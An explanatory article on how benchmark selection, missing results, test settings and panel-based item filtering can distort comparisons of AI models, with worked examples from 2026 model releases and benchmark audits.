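Dau and colleagues also quoted papers that had used part of the archive without explaining the choice. They did not accuse anyone, since the researchers might have picked their datasets before seeing any results, but they noted that outsiders could not tell. From about 2006 to 2011, users of the archive were asked to pledge informally to test on every dataset, and some who did so tested only a few.

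Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, examined how many existing methods could be ranked first if a researcher chose the datasets after testing. They ran 13 forecasting methods, seven classical and six based on neural networks, on more than a dozen standard datasets, then looked for the combinations of datasets on which each method ranked highest.

| Datasets chosen | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
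|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| 4 | 6 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| 6 | – | 10 of 13 |

The neural network TCN ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet a researcher could have presented it as the best method by choosing six datasets. That is a realistic number, since papers that introduce forecasting methods typically use three to six. The study measures how much room researchers have to select datasets this way, but does not estimate how often they have done so.

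Researchers have many opportunities to cherry-pick because datasets can be combined in so many ways. A researcher with 13 datasets can form 715 different sets of four, and a method needs to come first on only one of those sets to look like the best.

### What developers' release tables leave out

AI developers usually report more than four results. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a 40-row table comparing the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with four models from other companies.

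| Model | Rows with a score, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 23 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 8 |

Of the 160 cells for other companies' models, 89 are empty. Thirteen rows have no scores for those models, including both tests of long documents and five of the six rows on alignment. Only seven rows have a score for every model.

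OpenAI did publish some unfavourable results. Of the 27 rows that include at least one outside model, Astra leads on 21, ties on one and trails on five. It scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. It also trails Anthropic models on both composite indexes in the table from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

Astra leads more often where the table has gaps. It leads on four of the seven complete rows, and on 17 of the 20 rows with scores for only some outside models. With so few rows, this may mean little, since a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six. A simpler explanation may also be that nine of the 40 rows are tests OpenAI describes as internal, on which rivals do not publish scores.

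The page for Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, released the same week, has a shorter and fuller table. It covers 11 benchmarks and two outside models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The only empty cells are Opus 5's scores on two tests of long documents. Muse Spark trails at least one rival on five benchmarks. On a sixth, OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, the winner depends on the scoring rule, and Meta reported both results. Opus 5 leads 68.3% to 66.9% with partial credit, while Muse Spark leads 32.0% to 31.4% when only finished tasks count.

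Developers also choose which models to include in their tables. OpenAI's table does not include any Muse Spark model, and Meta's does not include Claude Fable 5 or any Gemini model. Muse Spark 1.3 may have come out too late for OpenAI to include, but Muse Spark 1.2 was already available.

Missing scores also affect researchers who compile public results. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, Kaliaperumal (2026) set out to compare six models using OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.6, but only 14 benchmarks had scores for all six. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average on those 14. Because OpenAI had chosen the benchmarks, this average is weaker evidence of how the six models compare than an average over independently chosen tests would be.

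The choice of benchmark can matter even when a developer reports on the right subject. Desai and colleagues checked which of their benchmarks appeared in 11 releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Most releases included a version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The releases for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 measured social bias only by accuracy on a benchmark called BBQ. But model rankings on BBQ accuracy resemble rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. A developer that reports only this measure may therefore appear to have reduced bias when its model has mainly become better at reasoning.

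### Innocent reasons for a gap

An empty cell in a results table is weak evidence of cherry-picking, because a result can be missing for many other reasons. The most obvious is cost. *GardenBench* cites one project that spent $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once, and research that found the cost of benchmarking leading models rising by three to 18 times a year.

A benchmark may also no longer be informative. Kaliaperumal notes that by 2024 four strong models were within four points of each other on MMLU. Other benchmarks have known faults, like those that led OpenAI to drop SWE-bench Verified.

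Some models are missing from a comparison because they cannot complete the test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) states that one version of a long-document test is too long for every non-Gemini model in its comparison. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because the models refuse most of the questions.

Organisations with no model to promote also leave gaps in the results they publish. The *Gemini 3 Flash* page from Epoch AI, a research group, compares four models on benchmarks the group selected, and lists several scores as "n/a". Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found a systematic gap in a sample of 62 models. Of the 27 closed models, 26 had a score from METR, an evaluation group that measures how long a task AI can complete, but none of the 35 models with public weights did.

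An innocent reason for omitting a result should apply to every model in the same position. OpenAI explains why the two Fable models are missing from the biology and chemistry rows, but not why Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are also missing. There may be a good reason for that too, but readers cannot check it.

Faulty items are an especially convenient excuse for dropping a benchmark after a poor score, because they are so common that a developer looking for genuine faults would often find them. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. Some of these may be false alarms. When the researchers compared the agent's findings on one benchmark with repairs that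 its maintainers had proposed, 58% matched exactly and 71% at least partly, although the maintainers' list was itself incomplete.

### How much the test settings matter

After choosing benchmarks, a developer can still choose among test settings. In each case below, one model has two scores under the same benchmark name.

| Setting | Model and benchmark | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
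| Number of attempts | GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench | 88.0% in one attempt | 99.2% within four |
| Majority voting | Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 school mathematics problems | 58% with one answer | 62% with the most common of four |
| Computing budget | GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5% with a 300-turn limit | 11.5% when it hit fewer limits |
| Reasoning mode | Muse Spark on Humanity's Last Exam | 39.9% in "Thinking" mode | 58% in "contemplating" mode |
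| Surrounding software | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% with standard software | 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models |
| Set of items | GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% in the official result | 13.3% on the public items |
| Conditions for a rival | Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% in OpenAI's table | 50.3% in Meta's table |

#### Attempts and voting

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reported the single-attempt scores in its main table and the four-attempt scores in the text.

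If every attempt at every item had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt, so by this formula it should have solved about 96% within four. It solved only 68.7%, because a model tends to fail the same hard items repeatedly. Extra attempts therefore help most on items a model can sometimes solve, and readers cannot convert a four-attempt score into a single-attempt one without more data.

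Counting an item as solved if any attempt succeeds also assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer. Kaliaperumal tested a small open model on 100 school mathematics problems after fixing the settings on a separate set. The model got 58 right with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of four answers, which requires no answer key, gave 62, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Counting a problem as solved if any of the four answers was right gave 79. A developer could truthfully report the 79, but someone who had to choose among the four answers without knowing the solution would do much worse.

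#### Computing budget

OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit recently discovered flaws in the Chrome browser. The table gives 39.0% for Astra, the new model, and 5.5% for Sol, so Astra's score looks about seven times as high. OpenAI explains in a footnote that Sol's score is low because of a 300-turn limit, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about 3.4 times that figure.

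In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied budgets more systematically for the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each attempt at a task, ten to 1,000 times the usual allowance. The models could also submit answers repeatedly, with or without being told whether each one was right.

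On several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, scores kept rising well beyond the usual budget. Repeated submissions raised scores on all five main benchmarks. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small budget can understate their advantage over older models. A developer could make an improvement look larger or smaller by choosing the test budget.

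According to *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Artificial Analysis measured Muse Spark at 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam in Thinking mode, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 44.7% and GPT-5.4 at 41.6%. Meta's own figure of 58% came from the contemplating mode. The two organisations tested different modes, so the 18-point difference does not show that Meta exaggerated. But comparing Meta's 58% with the rivals' independent scores would make Muse Spark appear clearly ahead instead of third.

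#### Surrounding software

The largest recent dispute over settings concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model must discover. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the score rose to 38.3% when the company turned on two settings it already used in its products. One lets the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and the other summarises old material when the context window fills up.

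According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which maintains the benchmark, replied that it uses standard settings for every developer to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI's objection was reasonable, because the same software can put some models at a disadvantage. The official software discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, which is a serious handicap for a model that relies on it. But if each developer chose its own software, the results would depend partly on how much work each had put into that software.

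ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two software setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard software, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning, at a cost of $19,000. The higher-scoring run cost less, so the gain did not come simply from more computing.

#### Subsets of items

Sol's official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, but OpenAI measured 13.3% on the public games with the same official software. The most likely reason for the gap is that the official score, like Astra's, comes from a different, partly secret set of games. A developer that reported only its result on the public games would have published a score more than five points higher.

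Removing faulty items can have a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues dropped the tasks their audit had flagged, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. Some models also changed rank. The higher scores may well be more accurate, but they are not comparable with scores on the full set.

#### Conditions for rivals

A rival model's reported score can depend heavily on which developer publishes it. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 26.9% in OpenAI's table, below Astra's 41.4%. In Meta's table Opus 5 scores 50.3%, which would put it ahead of Astra.

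OpenAI's table lists its own GPT-5.6 Sol at 18.1%, while Meta's lists it at 46.7%. Neither company seems to have lowered its rivals' scores on purpose, and the two tables probably use different versions of the test or different settings. Comparisons within each table may still be fair, but comparisons between the two are meaningless.

Developers have adopted different rules for reporting rivals' scores. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for the first Muse Spark model, says the company will use the higher of the rival's published score and Meta's own measurement, so any chance variation between the two favors the rival. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* says the company uses rivals' published scores by default, at their highest reasoning setting where possible. This protects rivals from careless testing, but it also means accepting whatever test settings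 they chose.

### The coding claims of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models in the first days of September 2026. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) observed that anyone who looked only at the published benchmarks might conclude that Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for coding, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. This conclusion comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, on which the developers announced the following scores.

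| Model | DeepSWE score at launch |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% |

Meta's and OpenAI's pages confirm their figures, but the ranking is much less certain. The gap between first and second is 1.3 points, which would be within sampling error even on a benchmark of 500 items. According to Marie, Meta ran its own model but took its rivals' scores from DeepSWE's public leaderboard. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4, but It Is Still Missing* (2026) adds that the leaderboard still had no score for Muse Spark two days after the release.

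DeepSWE is also the only coding benchmark that appears in both Meta's table and OpenAI's. Both companies report Terminal-Bench, but Meta uses version 2.1 and OpenAI uses version 4.0. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are the only two models in both tables, and their order depends on the version. Sol leads by 88.8% to 86.7% on version 2.1, while Opus 5 leads by 52.6% to 37.3% on version 4.0. Different settings may account for part of the reversal, but a developer could show either model ahead by choosing the version.

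How far Fable 5.1 is behind also depends on the test. In OpenAI's own table, it trails Astra by 6.7 points on DeepSWE and 6.1 points on an internal test of database migration, but by only about two points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and less than three on both versions of FrontierCode, another programming benchmark. The evidence suggests only that the leading models were close on several coding tests and that their order varied between tests.

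The published numbers also changed after release. On 5 September, Marie recorded OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 as 42.0% and 52.3%, the same as Anthropic's own figures. OpenAI's page now lists 44.5% and 52.6%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five metrics after the launch, and these two may be among them. Both changes favoured Anthropic, so they do not look like cherry-picking, but they show that a release table can be out of date within days.

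### Disclosed and undisclosed settings

When a developer discloses a favourable setting, readers know that the models were tested under different conditions. To work out how much the setting raised the score, they also need a score from the same conditions as the other models.

ARC-AGI-3 is a rare case in which a model's scores with both standard and non-standard software are public. OpenAI's table lists Astra at 99.9% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, a gap of 69.7 points. When both models use ARC Prize's standard software, Astra scores 62.7%, which is still more than twice Opus 5's score but only 32.5 points ahead. The other 37.2 points, over half of the reported gap, come from software that only Astra received.

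OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had used its own software for Astra. It did not add that the scores for Opus 5 and Sol in the same row came from the official software, although it had already shown that Sol did much better without that software. Opus 5 may also have scored much higher with different software. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 completed every level with Strands' own software. That figure is not directly comparable with Astra's unless Strands used the same games as ARC Prize, but it suggests that better software could close much of the gap between Opus 5 and Astra.

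If the developer does not disclose the setting, readers will credit the whole gap to the model. Such cases are hard to document because an outsider sees only an unexplained difference between two scores. *GardenBench* gives an example from 2023, when Google reported 71.8% for a Gemini model on MMLU and independent researchers measured 65.2%, both with five worked examples in the prompt. Another setting, chance, or an error by either side may explain the difference.

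People can also suspect selective reporting without enough evidence to confirm it. Osmani, a software engineer, reports that some online commenters worry a Terminal-Bench score might have come from a run with raised resource limits. Osmani calls this "a community observation, not an audited finding", and asks for the exact configuration to be published with the scores.

A developer can disclose a test setting without disclosing how it chose that setting. It might try ten prompts, publish the best score and print the winning prompt in full. Readers could repeat the test exactly, but they would not know that the score was the best of ten. OpenAI addressed this for FrontierCode, where it gave Astra extra instructions about writing clean code and stated that it had not optimised them for the test.

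OpenAI states that the scores throughout its table are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result among the model's settings for how long to reason. Readers can tell that OpenAI selected results, but not how many settings it tried or what the others scored. Part of the maximum may be luck, so a customer who picks one effort level for all tasks should expect somewhat lower scores than the table shows.

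## Choosing which questions a benchmark contains

A benchmark's maintainer chooses its questions before a developer chooses which scores to publish. The choice of questions can raise or lower every model's score together, or put one model ahead of another.

### Easier items and tilted items

Suppose a maintainer considers a candidate pool of 1,000 items for a benchmark. Models A and B each solve half of them. Both solve 250, only A solves another 250, only B solves another 250, and neither solves the last 250. The maintainer could choose which 500 to keep in either of these ways.

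| Set of items | Both solve | Only A solves | Only B solves | Neither solves | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 50% |
| Easier 500 | 200 | 125 | 125 | 50 | 65% | 65% |
| Tilted 500 | 125 | 150 | 100 | 125 | 55% | 45% |

The easier set raises both scores by 15 points, so it understates how often the models fail but still compares them correctly. The tilted set gives A a 10-point lead over an equally good model. To turn an even selection into the tilted set, the maintainer only has to swap 25 items, or 5% of the benchmark. The two scores still average 50%, so the set does not look unusually easy or hard.

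Anyone who has the full pool can detect the tilt by subtracting the number of kept items that only B solves from the number that only A solves. If the maintainer had drawn 500 items at random, this difference would average zero, with a standard deviation of

√(500 × 0.5 × 500/999) ≈ 11.2.

Here 0.5 is the share of the pool on which the models disagree, and the last fraction accounts for drawing half the pool without replacement. The actual difference is 50, about 4.5 standard deviations from zero. Random draws would produce a difference that large, in either direction, roughly once in 100,000 times.

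The usual statistical test will lead a reader who sees only the 500 kept items to the wrong conclusion. The models disagree on 250 of these items, of which A wins 150 and loses 100. If the models were equally good and nobody had selected the items, the difference in wins would have a standard deviation of √250, or about 16. The actual difference of 50 is more than three times that, so the reader would confidently conclude that A is better. The test accounts only for chance in a random draw of items, so it misses the effect of the maintainer's selection.

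Wohnig and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a maintainer keeps only the questions that model A solves and model B fails, so that A scores 100% and B scores zero.

The choice of questions can greatly change how models compare on real benchmarks. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, reports an experiment on models descended from two open families, Llama and Qwen. In five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the questions strongly favoured one family over the other, even among models with the same total score. By sorting questions on two features, the researchers turned a near-tie between the families into gaps of six to 11 points in either direction on two of the benchmarks.

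#### What the excluded items would have to show

Li also gives the general relation between a benchmark and its pool. If the maintainer excludes a share W of the items, then for any score that averages over items,

lead on the pool = (1 − W) × lead on kept items + W × lead on excluded items.

In the tilted example, A leads by 10 points on the kept half and trails by 10 on the excluded half, so the two models tie overall. When a maintainer excludes a larger share of the questions, a smaller deficit on them is enough to erase a lead. SWE-bench Verified kept 500 of 1,699 candidates, so the excluded share W is about 0.71. A model that led by 3 points on the kept items would lose its lead on the full pool if its rival were about 1.3 points ahead on the rest.

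The pool is not always a better measure than the selected questions, however. OpenAI excluded most of those candidates because reviewers had found serious problems in them, and a lead on flawed questions is weak evidence that a model is better.

Large exclusions are common, and maintainers often document them badly. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks for predicting links in networks, recommending products and searching documents. Seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the material they could have covered, and five had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe.

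On one of these, WN18RR, Li could measure whether the exclusions changed the ranking. WN18RR tests whether a program can predict relations between word meanings, but 63% of the relevant meanings had been left out of the possible answers. When Li restored them, the order reversed in one of 15 comparisons between programs. That reversal disappeared under another common scoring rule, and also when Li adjusted for how rare the restored meanings were. Excluding most of the relevant meanings therefore doesn't necessarily change which program leads.

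### Filtering items with a single model

A maintainer can bias a benchmark without meaning to. One common cause is a panel filter, which selects questions based on how a panel of models answers them. Maintainers usually do this for practical reasons. When leading models solve nearly everything in a benchmark, dropping the questions they solve leaves room to measure further progress.

The simplest panel is a single model, such as A. If the maintainer of the 1,000-item pool keeps only the items that A fails, 500 remain, and B solves 250 of them. A then scores zero and B scores 50%, although each solves half of the full pool.

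In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave an early statement of this problem and tested it on real models. They ran a filtering method called AFLite with 18 filter models on four datasets of language understanding and common-sense reasoning. Each filter model converts every item into a list of numbers that represents its content. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the training data, drops the items that most of them get right, and repeats until few easy items are left.

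Filtering with stronger models generally left items that were harder for all models. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. No model scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest model, where guessing would score about 33%.

The order of the models also depended on which one had done the filtering. No model rose when the filter was built on its own base model, and all but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places. Phang and colleagues accept that some of the general reshuffling was noise, because a few items can change the order when every model scores between 35% and 45%. But noise would not explain why models so consistently ranked lower when the filter shared their base model.

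#### Why filters collect faulty items

On the two datasets that record individual annotators' answers, stronger filters also kept more items on which people disagreed about the right answer. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. A filter cannot separate the three, because even a capable model fails an item whenever its answer differs from the answer key.

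The effect can be large even if errors are rare in the pool. Suppose five of 100 candidate items have wrong answer keys, and the filter model solves 80% of the sound items and none of the faulty ones. The filter removes 76 sound items and keeps 19, along with all five faulty ones. The share of faulty items rises from 5% in the pool to 21% in the benchmark.

Human reviewers can remove many of these errors after filtering, but this is harder than reviewing the original pool because the error rate is higher and the remaining items are difficult to check.

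### Filtering items by vote

More recent benchmarks often filter questions by how many of several models answer them correctly. BigCodeBench-Hard, a selection from a larger programming benchmark, keeps tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solve, among other criteria. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, removed questions that more than four of eight models answered correctly.

Suppose a panel has four models, A and three others, and an item is kept if fewer than half of them solve it, meaning one or none.

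| How many of the other three solve the item | If A fails | If A succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kept | Kept |
| One | Kept | Dropped |
| Two or three | Dropped | Dropped |

A's vote matters only in the middle row. There, an item that A fails stays in the benchmark and counts against A, while an item that A answers correctly is removed, so A gets no credit for it.

Li turns this into a proof by comparing A with an outside model that takes its seat. The two panels keep the same items except where the other votes are evenly poised and A and the outsider disagree. Let s be A's score on the items kept when the outsider votes. Giving the seat back to A brings in e items that A fails and removes l items that A solves, leaving n items in all. A's score falls by

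[e × s + l × (1 − s)] / n.

Neither term can be negative, so A's own vote can never raise its score, whatever the panel, the threshold or the pool. For example, suppose the outsider's panel keeps 100 items and A solves 20 of them. If A's return adds five items it fails and removes five it solves, A will solve 15 of 100, which matches the five-point loss given by the formula.

The proof assumes that the same answers are used in the vote and to compute the score. If the maintainer tests A again after filtering, A may solve some items it had failed by bad luck. Its score could then fall by less, or in principle even rise.

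#### How large the penalty is

Li used archived answers to estimate the penalty, drawing many random panels under the published rules. On BigCodeBench, a panel member lost 4.07 points when the panel had eight models and 0.39 when it had 96. On MMLU, under MMLU-Pro's rule, a member lost 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

Larger panels reduce the penalty because a single vote is less often decisive. On BigCodeBench, each doubling of the number of models roughly halved the penalty. On MMLU, it fell more slowly.

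In a panel of eight, the four-point penalty could easily decide a ranking, because it is larger than the gap between many leading models on the coding tests of September 2026. But the four points are the difference between a model's score as a panel member and its score as an outsider. They do not apply to a comparison between two members of the same panel, since both are penalized.

Li tested how much of the loss would remain with new answers by using BigCodeBench's two prompt formats, Complete and Instruct, which present the same tasks differently. Panels voted with their Complete answers, and Li then scored their Instruct answers. In panels of eight models, members lost 1.24 points on the Instruct answers, compared with 4.05 on the Complete answers used for voting. Across panel sizes, about a third of the penalty remained, whichever format was used for voting.

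If the filter had only caught each model on its unlucky answers, the penalty should have vanished with a new set. A third of it remained, which suggests that the filter also collected tasks that the model was bad at. Some of the two thirds that vanished may reflect weaknesses that appear in only one format, so Li's comparison does not give an exact split between luck and weakness.

#### Models that never voted

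A filter can also affect models related to the ones it uses, because models from one line, such as successive versions of Qwen, tend to fail similar items. Li compared eight-model panels containing four models from the same line with panels containing only one, where models of similar ability from other lines filled the remaining places.

Models of that line that had never voted scored 0.66 points lower on the items the concentrated panel kept, relative to similar models of other lines (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). Li detected a disadvantage in six of the seven lines tested. Each was under one point, the threshold Li had set in advance for a material effect.

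A larger panel does not necessarily fix this problem. As Li's random MMLU panels grew, they also contained more models from each line. The penalty from a model's own vote shrank, but the part added by related models did not. To reduce both effects, a maintainer needs a large, varied panel.

Li describes these studies as exploratory. They cover two benchmarks and identify model lines by name. They also use random panels, whereas maintainers choose theirs, and a maintainer that picked the eight best-known models might produce a larger or smaller penalty than the average random panel.

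### The questions that MMLU-Pro kept

MMLU-Pro filtered questions from MMLU using votes from eight models, four of them from the Llama 2 family, which Meta released in 2023. Li matched the released questions to the original MMLU by their text and found that 6,580 of the 13,147 original questions in the relevant subjects remained.

Five of the eight panel models had archived answers to all of these questions. On the questions that were kept, these models did 1.68 points worse than outside models of similar overall accuracy, after allowing for the general increase in difficulty. Li repeated the calculation with 53,130 groups of five models that had taken no part in the filter, and none showed so large a loss. Results varied widely among the five panel models. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points and Llama-2-7b lost 2.02, while Yi-6B gained 1.06.

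The models' ranking changed too. Li compared every pair among these five panel models and 70 other models not derived from them. In 261 of 2,775 pairs, the model that scored higher on the full set of questions scored lower on the kept ones. Random selections of the same size, with the same number of questions per subject, produced only 16 to 39 such reversals.

Most of the changes in order are weak evidence about ability. The 31 outside systems that scored below 40% on the full set of questions scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the kept ones, where guessing would score 25%. The filter had left almost no questions that these systems could answer, so their order was close to random. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, only seven of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random selections of questions.

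The Llama-2 line is the exception. When Li added 79 systems descended from the panel models, 36 reversals were too large to dismiss as chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. In all 36, the model that lost its lead descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b.

Difficulty alone does not seem to explain this. Li also compared the kept questions with random sets of questions with similar subjects, difficulty and answer keys. Of the 770 pairs of an outside system and a descendant of Llama-2-7b, 315 changed order on the kept questions, compared with 34 to 44 on the random sets.

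The pattern fits the algebraic prediction, but it does not prove that the votes caused it. The maintainers also removed questions in a later review, and the release does not show which questions they removed at each stage. Li's matched sets were also slightly easier than the real one. The penalty for panel members was unclear on MMLU-Pro's own questions, which have up to ten answer options instead of four. Li estimated it at 1.57 points there, but about one in seven groups of outside models lost at least as much.

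### Does Humanity's Last Exam favour newcomers?

Wohnig and colleagues make the best-known accusation against using a panel of models to filter questions. They write that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam chose five models and kept only questions that all five failed, which penalises those five and gives "any new model" an artificial advantage.

The exam's own paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), describes a slightly different rule. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. If a question called for an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. These questions make up 76% of the exam, so the accusation is correct for most of it, except about the number of models.

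The rule for multiple-choice questions was looser, to allow for lucky guesses. According to the paper's main text, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing, while according to an appendix, all but one had to fail. Scale Labs, which helps maintain the exam, says they could do no better than chance. These versions differ slightly. If one of four models gets a five-option question right, the panel's score is 25%, which meets the appendix's rule but is above the 20% expected from guessing.

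Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly went to human experts. The maintainers eventually published 2,500 and kept others private.

| Model | On the filter panel | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
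| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high setting (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

The panel members scored above zero mainly because models do not give the same answer every time. *Humanity's Last Exam* explains that the maintainers chose to keep questions that a panel member later solved instead of filtering again. The penalty to panel members is therefore smaller than if their original answers had been scored.

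The table does not show that every model outside the panel gains a visible advantage. Grok 2 was not on the panel and still scored below three of its members. The two highest-scoring models were also not on the panel, but they were newer and designed to reason at length, so they might have led on an unfiltered exam as well. Measuring the penalty for being on the panel would require the panel's individual answers and the rejected questions, which someone could use to rebuild the exam with different models on the panel.

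Wohnig and colleagues are therefore right about the likely direction of the bias, and readers should not use the exam to judge whether o1 was better than DeepSeek-R1. The half-point gap between the two models is within sampling error anyway.

The direct penalty matters less for current comparisons because today's leading models were not on the panel, although their predecessors were. OpenAI built four of the six panel models, so its later models might still be at some disadvantage. GPT-6 Astra trails Claude Fable 5.1 by 7.8 points on the exam. Shared lineage would explain that gap only if its effect were about 12 times the average Li found on BigCodeBench.

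### Where selection changed little

Li also examined three well-known subsets of programming benchmarks. SWE-bench Lite uses fixed rules to pick tasks of limited scope, SWE-bench Verified uses human review, and BigCodeBench-Hard uses model results among its criteria. For each subset, Li counted the pairs of systems whose order differed between it and its parent benchmark.

| Subset | Items kept | Pairs that changed order | Range for random subsets |
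|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 of 2,294 | 4 of 276 | 1–9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 1,699 | 2 of 276 | 0–6 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 of 1,140 | 935 of 11,628 | 615–975 |

All three counts are within the range for random subsets of the same size, and Li could not establish any reversal in them, which is good evidence against a large tilt. OpenAI's review roughly doubled GPT-4o's score but left the order of the 24 systems in Li's comparison almost unchanged, much like the easier set in the 1,000-item example.

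The evidence is weaker for small biases in selection. BigCodeBench-Hard has only 148 tasks, so its margins of error are wide, and its count is near the top of the range expected from random selection. A selection that lowered one model's score by two points could go unnoticed. About 8% of pairs changed order, so someone choosing between two close models could easily get a different answer from the subset than from the full benchmark, even if chance is the only reason.

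*SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of safety, security and privacy, uses a panel of models to steer the production of items. Its designers built the safety part with a panel of three small open models, then rebuilt it with three much stronger commercial ones. The difficulty of individual items changed considerably, with a correlation of 0.69 between the two panels. But the final rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.928, so about 96% of pairs kept the same order if there were no ties.

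That result suggests that maintainers can often change the panel without changing the overall ranking. It is weaker evidence about whether particular panel members lose points, because a few models can change rank while most pairs stay in order. On MMLU-Pro, likewise, the order among capable models outside the panel was stable, but one model line lost many points.

### Correcting and retiring items after scores are known

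Maintainers also change benchmarks after developers have published scores. They often have good reason, since models lose points for correct answers when the answer key is wrong. But by then maintainers can tell which models would gain from a correction, and they may look harder for errors in some questions than in others.

Suppose models A and B both score 80% on a benchmark of 500 items. The scoring wrongly rejects A's correct answers on 20 items and B's correct answers on another 20. A maintainer who reviews only the items that A failed will find the first 20 and drop them. A then scores 400 out of 480, or 83.3%. B had solved those 20, so it scores 380 out of 480, or 79.2%. Every deletion was justified, but A now leads an equally good model by about four points. This review has the opposite effect of a panel filter, because it removes one model's failures instead of preserving them.

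#### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains with funding from OpenAI. It has four tiers, and Tier 4 is the hardest.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. It released the corrected version on 12 June and described the changes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

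| Part of FrontierMath | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
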